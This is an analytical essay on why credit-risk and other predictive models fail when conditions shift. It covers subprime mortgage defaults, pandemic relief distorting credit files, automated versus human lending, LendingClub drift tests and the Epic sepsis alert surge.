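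The hypothetical lender estimated the band's probability of default from years in which it made the calls, so the estimate stays at 20% while 23% of the new borrowers default. The extra 3 percentage points of defaults use up nearly all of the lender's margin on the band.

### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an example of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response to the new policy. For instance, past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, but this relationship depends on how much inflation workers and firms expect. If a government raises inflation on purpose, they come to expect it and build it into wages, and the benefit for employment fades.

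Among borrowers with the same recorded features, the default rate is an average over everything their files leave out and over unrecorded economic conditions. It depends on whom the lender accepts, so a change in screening changes it even if no borrower's own risk has changed. The lending industry causes this concept drift itself. Lenders can't control a recession, but they decide how to screen borrowers, and they will change their screening when the rewards for it change.

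Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data that it predicts. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on the model in use, so the quantity to minimise is

E[error of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)].

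Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data its use produces leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the hypothetical lender charges borrowers more when their predicted probability of default (PD) is higher, and the higher charge makes them more likely to default. In the risky band, the true default rate is 17% plus 0.3 times the PD. With a PD of 20%, the default rate is 23%. After the lender refits the model to predict 23%, the default rate rises to 23.9%, and with further refits both rates settle at about 24.3%. If the multiplier were above 1 instead of 0.3, the gap between the predicted and actual default rates would grow with each refit.

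Subprime lending was performative to the extent that lenders chose loans that would look good in the models of investors and rating agencies. The Lucas critique is broader because it covers any change in policy or incentives. Rajan and colleagues studied the growth of securitisation as a whole, so their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the models.

### Evidence that lenders stopped screening

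The interest rates lenders charged came to follow the recorded features more closely, as we would expect if lenders had stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, and this spread narrowed about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones.

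Securitisation also gave lenders cheaper funding, which could have led them to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, so interest rates would have varied more among borrowers with the same credit score.

They also compared low-documentation loans with loans whose borrowers had proved their income and assets, because soft information should matter more when there is less paperwork. For this test they refitted the models each year on all earlier loans. The two groups had nearly equal errors for 2001 and 2002 loans, but by 2006 the shortfall was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 for the others. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in much the same postcodes, so local layoffs and falls in house prices should have affected them similarly.

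The comparison by documentation is better evidence than the larger errors among borrowers with low scores, because any event that multiplies everyone's risk produces larger errors for riskier people. The invented lender's downturn did this with no change in screening. But the comparison has two weaknesses. People who could not prove their income may have had less to fall back on when house prices dropped than people on the same street who could. And an error of 9.8 points is very large for loans on which soft information should have mattered less.

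As a control, Rajan and colleagues fitted models to early low-documentation loans and predicted defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low. The predictions were off by about 1 percentage point, on default rates of 11% and 12%. The incentive account predicts errors this small, but so does the house-price account, since house prices were rising in those years.

Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of features. The model uses a loan's interest rate as a sign of the borrower's risk, and each percentage point drop in the rate lowers the predicted odds of default by about a fifth. Between January 2001 and June 2003, the US central bank lowered its policy rate from 6.5% to 1%, which made loans cheaper for borrowers whose risk had not changed. Based on the model's weights, higher credit scores explain only about a third of the fall in predicted defaults between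 2001 and 2004, and lower interest rates probably explain much of the rest. If so, the model would have underpredicted defaults in those years even if lenders had not changed how they screened borrowers.

### How much falling house prices explain

Borrowers who can't keep up with their mortgage payments can sell the house and repay the loan, unless they owe more than the house is worth. Falling prices therefore lead to more defaults. But a leading national price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so falling prices can't explain the models' errors on loans made in 2004 or before.

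House prices clearly matter for the loans of 2005 and 2006. To measure their effect, Rajan and colleagues added a feature for how much house prices in the borrower's state actually changed in the two years after the loan. No lender could have had this information when making the loan.

| Shortfall in points | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted once, on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
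| Model refitted on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices known | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues conclude that about half of the refitted model's error remains. For 2006 loans, actual defaults were still more than a fifth higher than predicted, enough to eliminate the hypothetical lender's margin in its risky band.

The remaining 6.1 points of error may not come from weaker screening. Rajan and colleagues estimated the effect of house prices almost entirely from loans made while prices were rising. Comparing fast and slow growth reveals little about what happens when prices fall and people owe more than their homes are worth. A model fitted to such data could easily underestimate the resulting defaults, so house prices might explain the remaining error. Conversely, weaker screening may explain part of the error that disappeared after accounting for house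 prices, because badly screened borrowers were probably the first to default when prices fell. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge this interaction but do not measure it.

Refitting also looks more helpful in this table than it could have been in practice. The model for 2006 loans uses the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans, which were not complete until the end of 2007.

The securitised share also rose steadily across the whole market, along with much else, so its effect is hard to separate from other trends without figures for individual lenders, which Rajan and colleagues did not have. They cite a 2008 paper by Keys and colleagues that avoids this problem by comparing loans from the same period. It found that loans more likely to be securitised defaulted more often than similar loans that were less likely to be. Seru and Vig worked on both papers, so the second isn't independent support, but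 a market-wide trend could not produce its result.

### Model failure without private securitisation

The market for mortgage securities without government backing, which had included most securitised subprime loans, collapsed around 2008. If the growth of securitisation had been the main reason default models failed, the models should have become more stable after that. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a working paper from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, examined the period after the collapse.

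They used records of almost 24 million mortgages from 2004 to 2016. These included prime as well as subprime loans, and loans that banks had kept as well as loans they had sold. Default meant falling 90 days behind, or a worse outcome such as foreclosure, within 24 months. They fitted a separate logit model to the loans of each year and used it to predict defaults in all 13 years. These are some of the results for loans to buy a home:

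| Trained on loans from | Used on loans from | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 7.4% | 11.8% | −37% |
| 2007 | 2006 | 12.6% | 8.6% | +47% |
| 2007 | 2015 | 6.6% | 1.4% | +363% |
| 2015 | 2007 | 1.9% | 11.8% | −84% |
| 2012 | 2016 | 1.4% | 1.8% | −20% |

A one-year gap was enough for a large error when the economy was changing quickly, while the 2012 model stayed within 20% for four years of similar conditions.

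Kiefer and Mayock then gave the models "perfect foresight" by adding the actual changes in local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. The 2006 model's error on 2007 loans fell from 37% to 12%. But a model trained on 2009 loans still overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42%, even though both groups of loans were made after private securitisation collapsed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is more flexible than a logit model, usually did worse, so the logit model's rigidity does not fully explain the failures.

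The importance of individual features also changed. In the 2007 model, borrowing the full price of a house raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing less than 60% of it. In the 2016 model, the difference was 0.9 points. This effect fell to about a twentieth of its former size, a larger drop than in the overall default rate, which fell to less than a sixth of its former level.

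Kiefer and Mayock attribute the instability to a change in how lenders' records relate to borrowers' later outcomes. A household that borrows the full price of a home just before a boom soon has equity, while one that borrows the full price just before a slump soon owes more than the home is worth, even though their loan files look identical. Borrowers' expectations add to the problem. Kiefer and Mayock cite surveys in which households' forecasts of house prices roughly matched actual prices from 2003 to 2006 but diverged sharply from them starting in 2007. They also find support in a long-running survey of US household finances.

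They also cite a 2012 paper by An and colleagues, who fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages from 2003 and found that it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40%. The refitted model that Rajan and colleagues used had a similar shortfall for that year, 45%. Both screening and house prices changed between 2003 and 2006, so either could explain the 40% shortfall.

The post-2008 results show that models can fail without growth in private securitisation, but not that securitisation was harmless before 2007. Most lenders also kept selling their loans, and in the first nine months of 2019, 61% of new first mortgages went into securities backed by government agencies or government-sponsored companies. Lenders' behaviour changed after the crisis too, as they became much stricter. If they were also stricter about things missing from the records, models trained on crisis-era loans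 would overpredict defaults, which is what happened.

Neither explanation accounts for all the errors. House prices can't explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, so the remaining explanations are weaker screening and the misleading effect of lower interest rates. For 2006 loans, house prices explain at least a third of the original 25.5-point shortfall, and possibly much more. Weaker screening probably made that year's losses worse, but it is unclear by how much.

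### What each explanation implies for prevention

If changed incentives caused the models to fail, more historical data will not help. Rajan and colleagues warn that it may make predictions worse, because it mixes loans made under different incentives. They recommend extra caution after incentives change, until enough new outcomes are available. A lender or investor could also watch for changed incentives directly, by tracking the share of loans sold and checking whether interest rates still differ among borrowers with the same score. Another remedy is to make lenders keep some of the risk. If the invented lender had to keep 40% of its loans, the phone call would be worth 0.52, just above its cost.

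If the models failed because their training data included no downturn, the remedy is to train them on a longer history and test them on bad economic conditions. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logit models more stable but did little for the random forest. Better economic forecasts would help only up to a point, since large errors remained even with perfect knowledge of prices, unemployment and interest rates.

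A lender unsure which explanation is right therefore can't tell whether data on old loans will make its model more or less accurate. Comparing predictions with outcomes is useful either way. The two-year results for 2001 loans were complete by the end of 2003, and defaults were a third higher than a model like that of Rajan and colleagues would have predicted. Lenders could have seen this before they made the loans of 2005 and 2006, on which the errors were largest.

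Whitmore (2014), in *Anticipating market model failure*, writes that the rating agencies' dominant position gave them no incentive to keep their models up to date. He cites testimony to the US Congress that Standard & Poor's had 92% of the market for rating home-loan securities and would have earned nothing extra from a better model. By the time the agency revised its model in November 2007, even the last of the 2006 loans were almost a year old. The revision raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

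## What did the pandemic and the years after it do to credit models?

In 2020, credit models that relied on unemployment predicted too many defaults, whereas mortgage models before 2008 had predicted too few. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to almost 15% in April, yet borrowers fell behind less often than before. Government payments replaced lost wages and lenders let people skip instalments, so for a while losing a job was less likely than usual to lead to default. The relief also changed what credit files recorded, which made many borrowers look safer than they were.

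### Relief payments and distorted credit files

Congress sent cheques to most households and, until the end of July 2020, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned. Their risk of default actually fell, but only while the money lasted.

In a payment holiday, or forbearance, a lender lets a borrower pause or reduce payments for a time. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, if an account was up to date when the holiday began, the lender had to keep reporting it as up to date. Credit files therefore stopped showing missed payments, one of their clearest warnings, for these accounts during the holiday.

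Suppose payment holidays hide the missed payments of 500 borrowers who belong in the invented lender's risky band, so the model puts them in the safe band. Once the relief ends, they default at the risky band's usual rate of 20%. The safe band now has 8,500 loans and 500 defaults, a rate of 5.9%. The model predicts 725 defaults in total, but 800 occur. The margin drops from 2 to 1.55 per 100 lent, and the AUC from 0.66 to 0.62. Borrowers with clean files are now riskier as a group, which is a form of concept drift.

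Relief also affected the outcomes that lenders use as labels. A two-year loan granted in mid-2019 ran until mid-2021, so its label shows whether the borrower defaulted while government help was available. A model trained on such loans learns how people repay under relief but is then used to score people who no longer get it.

### The shrinking effect of unemployment in car-loan models

Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, measured how far the link between unemployment and default moved. They followed about 296,000 US car loans from 2000 to 2025. Every six months, each loan was up to date, 30 to 89 days late, in default, or closed without a default. Their model estimates the chance of moving from one of these states to another. For a loan that is up to date, it takes the form

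ln(chance of default ÷ chance of staying up to date) = borrower and loan terms + γ × rise in unemployment + δ × rise in house prices.

Both rises are changes over the past year in the borrower's state. Each extra point of unemployment multiplies the ratio on the left by e^γ. Fritsch and Prescott first fitted the model to data from 2000 to 2006, then refitted it every six months, adding the new data each time, and tracked how γ changed.

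In the 2006 version, one extra percentage point of unemployment raised the relative risk of default by about 16%. After the 2007–2009 recession the effect was a little under 10%, and after 2020 it was about 3%, where it stayed until the data ended in 2025.

These differences are large enough to change a lender's plans. Suppose the invented lender estimates what would happen if unemployment rose by four points by simply multiplying its PDs by the effect from each version of the model.

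| Data behind the estimate | Effect of one point | Effect of four points | Lender's default rate | Margin per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | +16% | ×1.81 | 14.5% | −1.89 |
| 2000–2019 | +9% | ×1.41 | 11.3% | +0.02 |
| 2000 to after 2020 | +3% | ×1.13 | 9.0% | +1.40 |

The same model, fitted to the same kind of records, predicts a serious loss, no profit or a fairly good year, depending on when the lender last refitted it.

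Fritsch and Prescott tested the effect on forecasts by using the weights from December 2019 and giving the model the actual path of unemployment and house prices. It still predicted about 1 percentage point too many defaults over 2020 and 2021, an overestimate of roughly 25%. The errors were largest for subprime borrowers when measured in percentage points, but largest for the safest borrowers as a share of actual defaults. A simpler model, which left out early repayment and the many late borrowers who catch up, overestimated defaults by 34%.

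Using weights from June 2020 removed about two thirds of the error. About half of that improvement came from the new unemployment weight and half from the other weights. But the June weights already reflected data from the first months of the pandemic, so no lender could have used them to prepare for it.

Fritsch and Prescott doubt that payment holidays explain the errors, because leaving out every loan that had entered one barely changed the model's predictions. This test is weak because it shows only that the model made similar predictions for loans with and without payment holidays. It does not measure how many borrowers on a payment holiday would have defaulted without it.

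Fritsch and Prescott also conclude that unemployment is becoming nearly meaningless for predicting defaults on car loans, which goes further than their evidence. Each refit adds new data without dropping any old data, so the months of 2020 remain in every later estimate. In those months unemployment rose by as much as 20 percentage points in a single state while defaults fell, and a few observations like that can keep γ low for years. They tried to correct for this with a separate term for 2020 and 2021, and γ was slightly higher but still low. That term adjusts for the average level of defaults in those two years, but γ still depends partly on comparisons between states, where relief would also have weakened the link between job losses and default.

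The decline during the 2007–2009 recession is harder to attribute to relief, since there was much less of it then. Defaults rose in that recession, but by less than the model predicted. So the effect of unemployment was probably unstable before the pandemic, and its size in the next recession is unknown. A bank that uses the 3% estimate in effect assumes that the government will step in again. The 16% estimate comes from a period whose only recession, in 2001, was mild.

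The same problem enters lenders' ordinary models through their training labels. An overestimate of 25% means actual defaults were a fifth below the forecast. If the invented lender trained on loans that defaulted a fifth less often than normal, it would estimate PDs of 4% and 16% and charge 4.4 and 11.6 per 100 lent. When defaults returned to 5% and 20%, its margin would be about 1 instead of 2, and it would lose money on the risky band.

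### Automated and human lending decisions

Fritsch and Prescott studied models that forecast losses on existing loans. Models used to decide who gets a new loan usually don't include the unemployment rate, so their predictions could not overreact to it. But those predictions could still be based on a distorted credit file with no correction for the distortion, whereas a person reading the same file might remember that millions of borrowers were on payment holidays.

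In normal times, human judgement is not obviously an advantage. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which a US car lender randomly assigned applications to either an algorithm or its human underwriters, the staff who approve and price loans. In a sample of 140,000 applications, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. These differences are relative, so a 6.8% reduction would take the default rate in the invented lender's risky band from 20% to 18.6%.

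The algorithm and the humans did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm did better on riskier and more complicated loans, where human performance fell sharply. According to *Rise of the Machines*, people have a limited capacity for complex problems, and their interests can differ from their employer's. Applications were assigned at random, so the two groups of borrowers should have been alike. This makes the study the best available evidence on how the algorithm compares with people, though it covers only one lender in the years before the pandemic.

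In *When Models Fail*, an unpublished paper written for the academic job market, Khoei (2025) asks whether the result reversed in 2020. She used loan records that US issuers of securities backed by car loans must file with the financial regulator. These records show whether software or a person approved each loan, and her sample covers almost 4.5 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

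Her basic method is difference-in-differences. If D is a default rate, the estimated effect on automated lending is

(D for automated loans after − before) − (D for human-approved loans after − before).

The subtraction removes anything that moved both default rates by the same number of percentage points. It doesn't correct for software usually getting the easy applications and people getting the doubtful ones, so Khoei looked for borrowers whom lenders had assigned to one or the other almost arbitrarily. At Nissan's finance arm, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and by 24 at 700. Borrowers who score 721 hardly differ from those who score 719, so a gap in their default rates should reflect whether software or a person made the decision.

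This second method is a fuzzy regression discontinuity, called fuzzy because crossing the cutoff changes only the chance of an automated decision. To estimate the effect of automation, the researcher divides the gap in defaults at the cutoff by the gap in automation. Khoei combined the two methods for about 180,000 loans within 20 points of a cutoff. She then made a broader comparison between lenders that relied entirely on software, such as Ford Credit, and lenders that used both software and people.

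| | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defaults on automated loans, near the cutoffs | +3.6 points | +9.1 points | +14.3 points |
| Approximate 95% range | −0.7 to 7.9 | 1.4 to 16.8 | 2.5 to 26.1 |
| Average default rate near the cutoffs | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Extra defaults at fully automated lenders | +1.2 points | +1.9 points | +2.6 points |
| Their default rate before the pandemic | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
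| Mixed lenders' default rate before the pandemic | 2.5% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions near the cutoffs before the pandemic, which agrees with the experiment's result for low-risk loans. Afterwards, the fully automated lenders did worse mainly among borrowers with low credit scores. The increase in 12-month defaults was close to zero for borrowers with scores at or above the median, and 2.6 points larger for those below it. The increase was also larger for borrowers with low incomes and for loans that were large relative to the car's value. The algorithm had its greatest advantage in the experiment with these kinds of borrower.

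Khoei argues that human underwriters saw that relief had inflated credit scores, expected layoffs in certain industries, and lent more cautiously. Software went on as before, because retraining it required loan outcomes that did not exist yet. Loans approved by people did become smaller relative to the car's value than loans approved by software. The records show the terms of the loans but not the underwriters' reasons, so Khoei is inferring that they recognized the scores were inflated.

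The estimates near the cutoffs are too large to take literally. An increase of 14.3 points is more than five times the average default rate in the sample. By the same method, loan-to-value ratios rose by 57 percentage points on automated loans relative to human-approved ones. That is hard to believe, because the average ratio was 102% and most loans were within about 20 points of it. The method estimates the post-pandemic effect from a jump in automation of only about 5.6 points at the cutoffs, so it magnifies any other difference there about 18 times.

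Results like these could also arise without any failure of automated lending. Defaults in Khoei's data fell overall after the pandemic began, presumably because of relief. If relief had halved every default rate, the 12-month rate would have dropped from 2.5% to 1.25% at mixed lenders and from 0.4% to 0.2% at fully automated lenders. A difference-in-differences estimate would then show automated lenders getting worse by 1.05 points, even though default rates had halved in both groups. The same calculation gives 1.95 points for 24 months and 3.05 for 36 months. Khoei's estimates for 12, 24 and 36 months are 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 points.

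Her comparison between lenders adjusts for credit score and income in each period, which should remove part of this effect. Some of it would remain if mixed lenders had riskier borrowers than automated lenders at the same score. The adjustment is weaker near the cutoffs because her equation gives the credit score the same weight before and after the pandemic. Before the pandemic, 4.8% of loans below the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months, compared with 3.5% of those above. If relief halved both rates, the gap would shrink by 0.65 points. Dividing that by the 5.6-point jump in automation gives an apparent effect of almost 12 points.

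Khoei finds that the gap between automated and human decisions narrowed in the third year, and takes this as a sign that lenders had retrained their software. The gap would also narrow if defaults were returning to normal as relief ended. Comparing proportional changes in default rates would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment is good evidence that software made better decisions than people at one lender in calm years. Khoei's paper gives some reason to think this advantage disappears when conditions change suddenly, but the size of the reversal is very uncertain and may be much smaller than she estimates. Mixed lenders cut the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used software alone.

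### Why online business lenders stopped lending in March 2020

Some lenders responded to doubts about their models by not using them. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies a platform that passes small businesses' loan applications to dozens of online lenders. These lenders rely on credit scores, bank statements and statistical models, and usually have not dealt with the business before.

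Businesses submitted more than twice as many applications in March 2020 as a year before, and the applicants had stronger records. Their average credit score was 671, up from 652, and their bank balances were 47% higher. Even so, the chance of an offer fell from 48% at the start of the month to 14% at the end. Past records had become a poor guide to these businesses, since a restaurant could submit three months of excellent bank statements in the same week that its state ordered it to close.

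The researchers have given two explanations for the collapse. In the published paper, they blame model risk, arguing that lenders kept using their models unchanged until they realised that the models no longer applied, and then stopped. In an earlier version, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), revised in November 2022, they argued that lenders had mainly run out of money. The National Bureau of Economic Research now lists that working paper, under its old number, as *Models Behaving Badly*. The two versions interpret the same evidence differently, so they should count as one study.

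Both readings start from the same pattern, in which most lenders made offers at nearly their usual rate and on nearly their usual terms, then almost stopped within days rather than gradually becoming stricter. Offers to restaurants fell by an extra 18 percentage points after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, so lenders made some adjustment for risk, but the chances of an offer fell at a similar rate for applicants with strong and weak records.

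The argument that these lenders ran short of money rests on how they fund themselves. A bank can lend out deposits, which tend to grow in a crisis. Online lenders borrow from investors or sell their loans to them, under contracts that cut off new money when too many existing loans go unpaid. At OnDeck, a publicly traded online lender, the share of loans that borrowers were not paying rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% three months later. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally left the platform first, as one would expect if their contracts were the first to cut off new money.

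Ben-David and colleagues also compared different lenders' answers to the same application, since the platform sent each one to between five and six lenders on average. In January and February, lenders that specialised in riskier borrowers were more likely to make an offer. This difference vanished in March because those lenders pulled back more. The applicant was the same in each comparison, so the cause had to be the lender. In the 2022 version of the paper, they call this hard to reconcile with model risk, because cautious lenders should have been the most worried.

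That argument is not decisive. A lender that specialises in weak borrowers fits its model to people who have little money to spare and whose repayments depend heavily on the state of the economy. Such a lender may have had better reason than a cautious one to distrust its own model, even when both were assessing the same applicant. The two causes are also connected, because investors fund these loans based on predicted losses and stop when they no longer believe the predictions. The 2022 version acknowledges that a lender that has lost faith in its model behaves in exactly the same way as one that has lost its funding.

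The lenders' statements at the time support both readings. In April 2020, OnDeck told investors that it had "proactively tightened credit policies" because new applications carried more risk, but its finance chief said on the same call that liquidity and funding had become the top priority. As a listed company, OnDeck had good reason to present a cut in lending as a choice. The president of Kabbage, another online lender, told the *Financial Times* more bluntly that the firm was responsible for losses on loans whose borrowers had no revenue because they had closed.

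On balance, funding explains the order in which lenders left better than model risk does, while model risk may explain why investors and lenders became so nervous at once. Neither explanation shows whether the models' predictions were wrong, because neither is based on how many loans defaulted. One class of Kabbage's notes, issued at 100, traded at about 6 in early April and at 90 by mid-July, which suggests that the worst fears did not come true. Still, no lender in March 2020 had evidence about repayment during a lockdown, so the models were no longer valid for new loans.

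### Inflation, higher interest rates and the return of student-loan reporting

In the years after the emergency, the strain came from inflation and rising interest rates. US consumer prices in June 2022 were 9.1% higher than a year before, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Unemployment stayed low throughout, so a loss model with unemployment as its only economic input would have shown no sign of this strain.

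Higher interest rates directly affect new borrowers. On a car loan of $31,000 over 68 months, a rise in the rate from 4.5% to 7.5% adds about $44 to the monthly payment. A model that includes the payment as a share of income will account for this increase, but not for the higher cost of rent and groceries. A model that uses the interest rate as a sign of risk will now rate new borrowers as riskier, whereas falling rates after 2001 probably led subprime mortgage models to rate borrowers as less risky.

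Fritsch and Prescott added market interest rates and used-car prices to their model, but this made no meaningful difference. That result offers limited reassurance, because only the last few of the 25 years of data include a rapid rise in rates, and pandemic relief had already distorted the data by then.

Student loans distorted credit files for longer than any other debt. The US government paused payments on federal student loans in March 2020 and restarted them in October 2023, but for another year it did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus. The first of these missed payments reached credit files in early 2025. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's household debt figures, the share of student debt at least 90 days overdue rose from under 1% at the end of 2024 to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025 and about 10% in the second.

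Much of that jump reflects a change in reporting. Many of these borrowers had been struggling, or had not resumed paying, well before their files showed it. The invented lender's 500 hidden borrowers now move back into the risky band at about the same time. Their scores fall, although their circumstances may not have changed that quarter. For some borrowers, a missed payment may also be a weaker sign of risk than it was in 2019, because after a break of more than three years they had lost track of a loan or of the company that collected it.

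These dates leave a long gap in the data that a US lender can train on without adjustment. The outcomes of two-year loans granted after March 2018 run into the pandemic. The application files for loans granted from the start of the pandemic to the end of 2024 omit missed payments on federal student loans. Among people with federal student loans, those who borrowed in 2025 are therefore the first new group with both normal files and normal outcomes, and their two-year results will only start to be complete in 2027. Until then, a lender has to choose between clean data from before March 2018, when inflation and interest rates were low, and recent data that relief has altered.

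## How much accuracy does an unattended model lose?

A model left unchanged for a few ordinary years might lose much less accuracy than one used through the extreme conditions of the 2008 crisis or the pandemic. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi and colleagues tested for this loss using personal loans from LendingClub, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online. They trained models on 134,804 loans granted in 2013 and applied them, unchanged, to 293,057 loans granted in 2016.

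### LendingClub loans three years later

They used three types of model: logistic regression (also called logit), a random forest, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. For comparison, they also tested each type on 2013 loans held out of training.

| | AUC, 2013 loans | AUC, 2016 loans | Brier score, 2013 loans | Brier score, 2016 loans |
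|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.127 | 0.175 |
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.653 | 0.128 | 0.175 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.622 | 0.130 | 0.180 |

The models ranked the 2016 borrowers by risk at least as well as the 2013 ones. Their predicted default probabilities were much less accurate, because the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. Calibration error was measured by sorting the borrowers into ten equal groups by predicted risk and averaging the gaps between predicted and actual default rates. It was between 7.1 and 8.1 percentage points on the 2016 loans. If the invented lender's defaults rose in the same proportion, its margin would drop from 2 to about −0.4 per 100 lent, even if its model still ranked borrowers equally well.

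The Brier scores got worse by 0.047 to 0.049, but this is weak evidence that the models themselves got worse. A forecaster who gave every borrower the true average default rate would score 0.132 on the 2013 loans and 0.179 on the 2016 loans, also a rise of 0.047. The default rate was closer to one half for the 2016 loans, which makes individual outcomes harder to predict.

To test whether the relationship between the features and default had changed, Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on four fifths of the 2016 loans and compared them with the old models on the remaining fifth. If the relationship had changed a great deal, the new models should have ranked borrowers much better. Their AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher, and some of that gain may come from their larger training set of 234,445 loans.

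The researchers also tested how much of the calibration error a single adjustment could remove. They multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, as for a label shift, choosing the factor that made the average PD match the 2016 default rate. This removed 64% to 93% of the error. The factor was roughly 1.6, which would raise the invented lender's PDs from 5% and 20% to about 8% and 29%. No lender could have made this correction in 2016, because it uses the outcomes of the loans it corrects. The researchers used it as a diagnostic, and the result suggests that most of the error was in the overall level of risk.

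### What the LendingClub test could have missed

A finding of little change is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect change, so Shoeibi and colleagues tried their test on data they had deliberately altered. They changed the outcomes of some loans from 2016 using a rule based on credit score and debt-to-income ratio. They applied the rule at three strengths, which changed 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the outcomes. They then checked whether the AUC gap between old and new models grew by at least 0.05, a threshold they had set in advance.

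Only the strongest change passed that threshold, and it did so every time only for the random forests. The medium change widened the average gap by just 0.021, although it altered about one outcome in 22. The number of altered outcomes equaled a fifth of the number of defaults, so a real shift of that size could easily have looked like stability.

A more serious reason to doubt the rise in defaults is that the data set excludes loans that borrowers were still repaying, and defaults are usually recorded sooner than full repayments. If 15.6 out of 100 loans default and 33 others are still open when someone copies the records, the default rate among the remaining 67 loans is 23.3%, even though no borrower has become riskier.

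Shoeibi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how much of the rise comes from this selection. LendingClub's own loan files suggest that selection could account for most of it. The files list about 434,000 loans for 2016, so about a third of that year's loans are missing from the study, whereas almost none are missing for 2013. The study's roughly 68,000 defaults for 2016 are 15.7% of all the loans listed for that year, nearly the same as the 2013 rate. The final 2016 rate must be higher, since some of the missing loans will have defaulted later, but these data don't show how much higher. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can still rank borrowers well after three years, but weak evidence about how quickly its predicted probabilities become inaccurate.

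### Ageing in other industries

An earlier study covered far more ground. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four types of model with 32 sets of records, which gave 128 pairs. The records covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital's outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. In each trial, the researchers trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a random later time. They then calculated

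relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at release.

In the study, models got worse with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs, though not all in the same way. Some errors grew slowly. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model on the same records stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would hide. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, and these swings were larger when the model was trained on only three months of data instead of a year.

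The 91% figure does not apply to credit models. The paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to be counted, and its metric, squared error, measures neither AUC nor calibration. Its only financial task was predicting the next day's share price. The researchers also chose records without abrupt changes, so they studied slow ageing and left out the sudden shocks that matter most to lenders.

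A fixed model's expected error can grow only if the joint distribution of features and outcomes changes, even if a chart of the outcomes doesn't reveal the change. Steady growth can be enough. For example, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one it was fitted to. Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate on drifting data while others failed on data that looked steady. They go too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift. Their results support only the narrower claim that visible drift is a poor guide to which models will fail.

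Studies disagree on whether flexible models age faster than simple ones. In Hand's comparison on loan applications, a tree model's lead over a linear rule shrank over time. Sime (2026), in *Machine learning model stability*, reports that gradient boosting and neural network credit models extended their lead over linear ones over five years. Sime works for Jaywing, a consultancy that sells software for building such models, and his article gives charts but no underlying data. The lead could also have grown while every model got worse, if the linear ones got worse faster. Sime finds that models of any type age badly when fitted too closely to their development data, and this explanation for failures is consistent with Hand's result.

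### The Epic sepsis model in the pandemic

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when that estimate is high. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused these alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

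Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first Covid-19 case in each health system. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts still rose from 953 to 1,363.

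Cancelled operations explain part of this increase. Even if none of the patients who disappeared would have had an alert, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14% of those who remained. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must come from additional alerts.

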